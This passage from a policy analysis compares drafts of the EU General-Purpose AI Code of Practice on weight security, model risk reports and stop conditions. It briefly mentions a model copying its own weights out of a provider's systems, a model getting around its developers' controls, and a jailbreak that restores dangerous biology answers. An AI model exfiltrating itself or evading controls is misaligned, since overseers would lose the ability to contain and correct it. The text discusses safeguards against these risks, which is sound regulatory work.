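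The companies wanted to delete Measures 12.3 and 12.4, which cover stored weights and access to them. They argued mainly that existing law already protects intellectual property, including model weights. This argument is weak because intellectual property law protects the owner's interests, whereas Article 55 is meant to protect the public. Intellectual property law also works mostly by letting the owner sue after a theft, which is little use against a criminal group that already has the weights.

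They also warned that disclosing where a company stores its weights would create security risks. But Measure 12.3 required a register of these locations without requiring its publication, and Measure 12.7 allowed public documents to omit details that would weaken security.

The companies made a stronger case against particular controls. A rule that weights must be stored on dedicated devices prescribes one method when another might protect them equally well. A duty to adopt confidential computing "once available and practical" leaves a company unsure when the duty begins. The companies also found terms such as "algorithmic insights" unclear. They were less convincing when they wrote that the Commitment contained untested controls and conflicted with existing European AI security standards, because they identified neither the controls nor the standards. They also did not estimate the cost.

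Another objection was about outside evaluators, who would get deep access to a model's inner workings under the second draft. The companies called this a red line and wanted evaluators to use only an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Everyone with deep access is a possible source of leaks, but an evaluator without it may miss a capability that should put the model in a higher tier.

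### The security goal in the final Code

The European Commission's final Code no longer requires Signatories to meet a RAND level. Under Commitment 6, each Signatory instead defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the Signatory expects. The goal must account for the model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones, which deals with the problem of securing a half-trained model.

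The provider therefore has more discretion than under the second draft. It must plan for state attackers only if it expects them, and the Code no longer describes the non-state attackers as well-resourced.

Most of the controls that the companies wanted to delete remain in an appendix, which gives an objective for each one. The objective of encryption, for example, is to prevent unauthorised access during storage and transfer. A provider may replace any listed control with others that achieve the same objective, which is close to the outcome-based approach the companies had asked for. The requirement for dedicated devices has been removed, and confidential computing now applies "as appropriate". The appendix also leaves out algorithmic insights, so it protects unreleased weights but not the unpublished methods behind them, which Sub-Measure 12.2 would have covered. The joint paper may not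 have caused these changes, since the chairs received 336 responses to the second draft.

The final text also exempts a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This addresses much of CDT Europe's objection about cost, and it will exempt more closed models as open ones improve. The Commitment does not specify how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better in a field such as virology.

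Providers must now treat the model itself as a possible insider threat and reduce the risk that it copies its own weights out of their systems, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. They must also check training data for signs of tampering, a form of sabotage that Sub-Measure 12.2 had not covered.

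## Model reports and the decision whether to proceed

After a provider has mapped its risks, chosen its safeguards and secured its weights, it still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to finish or release. Measure 13 of the first draft covers the evidence for this decision, and Measure 14 covers the decision.

### What goes into a report

The Safety and Security Framework (SSF) covers all of a provider's models, while each Safety and Security Report (SSR) covers only one. For example, a company might promise in its SSF to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. It would then report each model's results in that model's SSR.

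Under Measure 13, a Signatory would write an SSR for every model with systemic risk that it develops, even if it never releases the model. It would update the report at milestones during training and at least every six months during deployment. The report would contain:

- the results of the risk assessment, both before and after mitigations (13.2);
- the results of tests of the safety and security mitigations (13.3 and 13.4);
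- any cost-benefit analysis that the provider used to justify deployment (13.5);
- enough scientific detail for an independent assessment of the methods (13.6);
- the results of a review, which could be internal but would be external at higher levels of severity (13.7).

The risk before mitigation matters because it is roughly the risk the public would face if someone stole the weights or removed the safeguards. A company that reported only the risk after mitigation could conceal how much safety depended on a single filter. Detail on methods matters because a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers spent too little time on it.

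Under Sub-Measure 13.1, the report's length, timing and outside scrutiny would be proportional to the model's indicators or tiers. This saves work on low-risk models, but a provider that wrongly put a model in a low tier could write a shorter report with less outside scrutiny, making the mistake harder to find.

Sub-Measure 13.8 would require any SSR that the provider shares with the AI Office to be the one it uses for its own decisions. This would stop a company from writing a frank report for its executives and a reassuring one for the regulator. Under Measure 20, the provider would send the report before making the decision, but the draft sets no minimum period, so the AI Office might receive it the evening before a launch.

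### Stopping, continuing and involving outsiders

Under Measure 14, the provider would describe in its SSF how it decides whether to proceed with a model, and would base each decision on the SSR. The description has three parts.

Sub-Measure 14.1 covers the conditions under which the provider will stop developing or deploying a model, withdraw it or delete it. The provider judges these conditions with its safeguards in place. Deletion goes further than withdrawal because someone can still steal the weights of a withdrawn model. Neither does much to reduce the risk from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

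Sub-Measure 14.2 covers the conditions for continuing after all, for example through better mitigations or a cost-benefit analysis. Under Sub-Measure 14.3, the provider would state when outsiders, including the AI Office, will have input into a decision or must authorise it.

The draft contains no stop conditions of its own. As with the tiers, each provider would write them for itself.

The invented company from the earlier example put its model in tier 3 of 4 for helping untrained people plan a biological weapon. Under its SSF, the company cannot release the model if untrained testers can still plan more than four of ten key steps with the safeguards switched on.

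Without safeguards, the testers plan eight steps correctly. With refusals and filters, they plan three correctly, but those who split their questions across several accounts plan six. The company records all three results in the SSR, and outside biologists review them because the tier is high.

Six is above the limit, so the release stops under 14.1. The company has two options under 14.2. It could restrict detailed answers about biology to vetted laboratories, repeat the tests, and release the model if the score falls to three. Or it could keep the safeguards as they are and argue that the model's value for vaccine research outweighs the risk. It would have to include that analysis in the SSR and send the report to the AI Office before the release. But it would not need anyone's permission if it had written in its SSF that no outsider has to authorise its decisions.

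Suppose the company adds the restriction and releases the model. Five months later, researchers find a jailbreak that brings the score back to seven. The company must then update its SSR, and if its SSF lists such a result as a reason for withdrawal, it takes the model offline.

### Can benefits outweigh an intolerable risk?

The cost-benefit route is hard to reconcile with Measure 12, which requires the provider's mapping of safeguards to be designed "at a minimum" to keep risk below an intolerable level. That level could be a hard ceiling, so that a cost-benefit analysis can only justify risks below it, or a good enough analysis could justify exceeding it.

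Taken alone, Sub-Measure 14.2 supports an override. It applies when a provider has met one of its own stop conditions despite its safeguards, and it allows the provider to continue after better mitigations *or* a cost-benefit analysis, with no exception for the intolerable tier. The drafters also wanted the rigour of the analysis to match the tier, which suggests they expected some analyses at high tiers. Measure 12 strictly concerns the design of the mapping, not the decision about a model.

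The rest of the draft supports treating the intolerable level as a ceiling that benefits cannot override. If enough benefit could justify an intolerable risk, Measure 12 would no longer set a minimum. The cost-benefit analysis would still be useful under a ceiling, because providers have to describe how they will reduce risk further below the intolerable level. They could also set stop conditions below that level and use an analysis to justify lifting them. Finally, under the preamble to the systemic-risk rules, Signatories resolve doubts in light of the effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks.

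The ceiling is therefore the better reading of the draft as a whole, but the drafters should have written it into 14.2. As the text stood, a company under commercial pressure could have plausibly argued that the draft allowed it to release a model it had classed as intolerably risky.

The draft also doesn't specify whose costs and benefits count. A company could weigh its customers' gains, or even its own revenue, against a risk to people who never use the model.

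### Objections to disclosure and outside assessment

ACT asked for Sub-Measures 13.6 and 13.8 to be deleted. On the EU AI Office's form, it called the burden of providing enough detail for independent assessment "untenable" and argued that the other Sub-Measures would supply adequate information. But the other Sub-Measures mostly require results, which an outsider can't check without knowing the methods. ACT's comments on several neighbouring provisions even asked for disclosures to include "the methodologies and outcomes of testing", so its objection was to the amount of detail. That objection is partly justified for small firms, because Sub-Measure 13.1 adjusts the report to the model's risk, not the company's size.

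On 13.8, ACT argued that companies should never have to give internal decision-making information to a government body, least of all one that enforces the law. This overstates the rule, which covers the SSR and not emails or minutes. In the second draft, the chairs reported a better argument from other respondents, that company lawyers might start to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. That would be a serious problem, because the reports depend on this research. But without the rule, a company could more easily leave its own doubts out of the copy it gives the regulator.

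CCIA Europe argued on its Disruptive Competition Project blog that the draft would force companies to disclose highly sensitive data and lacked safeguards for trade secrets, but it did not name the provisions it meant. The claim is wrong for SSRs, because providers could redact sensitive commercial information from the published version, and the draft refers to the AI Office's legal duty to keep what it receives confidential. However, a provider could redact a trade secret only if the harm from disclosure was disproportionate to the benefit to society, and the draft doesn't specify who would judge that.

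CCIA Europe also objected to mandatory third-party assessment. It argued that the EU's legislators had already rejected the idea, that providers should decide whether and when to involve outsiders, and that few outsiders could do the work in time. Article 55(1) requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to carry it out. Assessors were also scarce, and the drafters themselves referred to the "current immaturity of the industry". But a company that assesses its own model has a financial interest in the result, so the shortage is a better argument for starting with the most dangerous models than for leaving the choice to providers. Sub-Measure 13.7 did this by requiring external review only at higher levels of severity. Measure 17, which Working Group 4 wrote, went further by calling for "sufficient" independent testing before deployment.

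### Objections to the stop conditions

ACT thought it generally helpful for an SSF to describe how a company makes its decisions, but still wanted to remove all of Measure 14. It argued that no company can list every reason for not proceeding "unless they can predict the future". ACT confused reasons with conditions here, because a company can promise not to release a model with a residual risk in tier 3 or above without foreseeing what would raise the risk to that level.

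ACT also considered the conditions redundant, because a failed risk assessment would already be a reason to stop. It should be, but a risk assessment only measures risk. Without Measure 14, the draft would not have required providers to state in advance which results would make them stop.

ACT's last objection was that 14.3 implied that companies should seek the AI Office's input or permission, which the Act does not require. ACT was right about the Act, but 14.3 only requires a provider to state *when* outsiders will have input or must authorise a decision, and a provider could answer "never". ACT's reading is understandable, because "when" suggests that there will be such occasions, which "whether and when" would not have done.

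ALLAI wanted much stricter rules, including a requirement that providers ask whether they should develop and deploy a system in the first place ("Question 0") and a duty not to do so if the system poses a systemic risk. Taken literally, that duty would ban every model Measure 14 covers, since the Act classifies them all as models with systemic risk. The Code could not have gone that far, because the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate those risks. A duty to stop when the risk remains intolerable after mitigation would have been compatible with the Act and would have closed the gap in 14.2. Question 0 also addresses a real omission, because Measure 14 relies on the report about a model and so has little bearing on whether to start building one.

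The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee found "deployment" ambiguous and suggested "release" instead. In Measure 14, "deployment" seemed to mean making a model available for use, whereas the committee associated the term in the Act with those who integrate a model into a working AI system. "Release" would be clearer, but it would not cover a company that uses an unreleased model for its own research. Such use can also be dangerous, for example if the model can get around its developers' controls.

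### What individual providers said

None of the best-known providers (Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic) appears to have published its comments on the first draft. The EU AI Office had promised to keep responses to its survey confidential, but respondents could still publish their own, as ACT did. Google Germany listed six papers on the Code in the German parliament's lobby register. It sent one in October 2024, before the first draft, and the other five in January and February 2025, after the second draft.

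Providers had other ways to give their views. Bertuzzi (2024), in *AI model providers quizzed ahead of EU code of practice's first draft*, reported that companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta had been asked about their best practices to inform the text. CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicted in its analysis of the first draft, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, that the most relevant exchanges would take place in the separate workshop for providers. It expected providers to call many of the measures too burdensome and to argue that transparency would undermine trade secrets.

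Later documents fit that prediction, though they don't show what any company thought of Measures 13 and 14 in November 2024. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the same lobby register, opposed requiring providers to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. According to the paper, this would divert safety staff to redundant paperwork, and providers should update their model reports only after major shifts in a model's risk. When Google agreed to sign the final Code, it still warned about "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets, according to PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*.

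### Reports and decisions in later versions

The chairs revised both Measures in the second draft and again in the final Code. They renamed the SSR the "Safety and Security Model Report", or Model Report.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that need a report | Every model with systemic risk that the provider develops | Those it places on the EU market | Those it places on the market |
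| What the AI Office sees | The same report as the company's decision-makers | The reasoning behind the decision | A detailed justification and an account of how the provider decided |
| Continuing after a stop | Better mitigations or a cost-benefit analysis | Mitigations, with any further assessment needed to show that the risk is below the unacceptable level | Mitigations, then a new assessment that finds the risk acceptable |
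| Outside input | State when outsiders have input or must authorise | State if and when they have input, with none required | Describe whether and how their input affects decisions |
| Models already in use | Withdraw or delete | Withdraw and fall back on another model | Restrict, withdraw or recall |

The chairs removed the cost-benefit route in the second draft, which settled the ambiguity in favour of a ceiling. They still encouraged providers to consider a model's benefits in the report. They also clarified that a provider could use stop conditions beyond those in its framework, which addressed ACT's complaint about predicting the future.

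The stop rule is much stronger in the European Commission's final Code. The first draft required a provider to write down its own conditions for stopping. Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, a Signatory may proceed with the development, "making available on the market" or "use" of a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable. The quoted terms replace "deployment", so the rule also covers a company's internal use.

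This falls short of the ban ALLAI had asked for. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a provider that finds a risk unacceptable must implement appropriate mitigations, but may then reassess the model and proceed if the result is acceptable by its own criteria.

The AI Office gets better evidence than the first draft would have guaranteed. For each relevant test, the provider must describe the method and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, though small firms may give less detail. This requirement preserves much of the purpose of 13.6. The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and a provider that used none for its model evaluations must explain why it was exempt. The provider must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the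 model hasn't changed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter's minimum standard for risk management "goes far beyond current industry practices". But the AI Office may see the evidence later than under the first draft, because the provider no longer has to send the report before deciding whether to proceed, only by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

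The narrower scope of the reports matters most for models that a company builds and uses but never sells. Measure 4.2 applies to these models, but the company doesn't have to write a Model Report for them. The full risk assessment is also mandatory only before a model goes on the market and when certain later changes occur. Until then, a decision to stop depends mainly on lighter tests during development, which may lead the company to carry out a full assessment.
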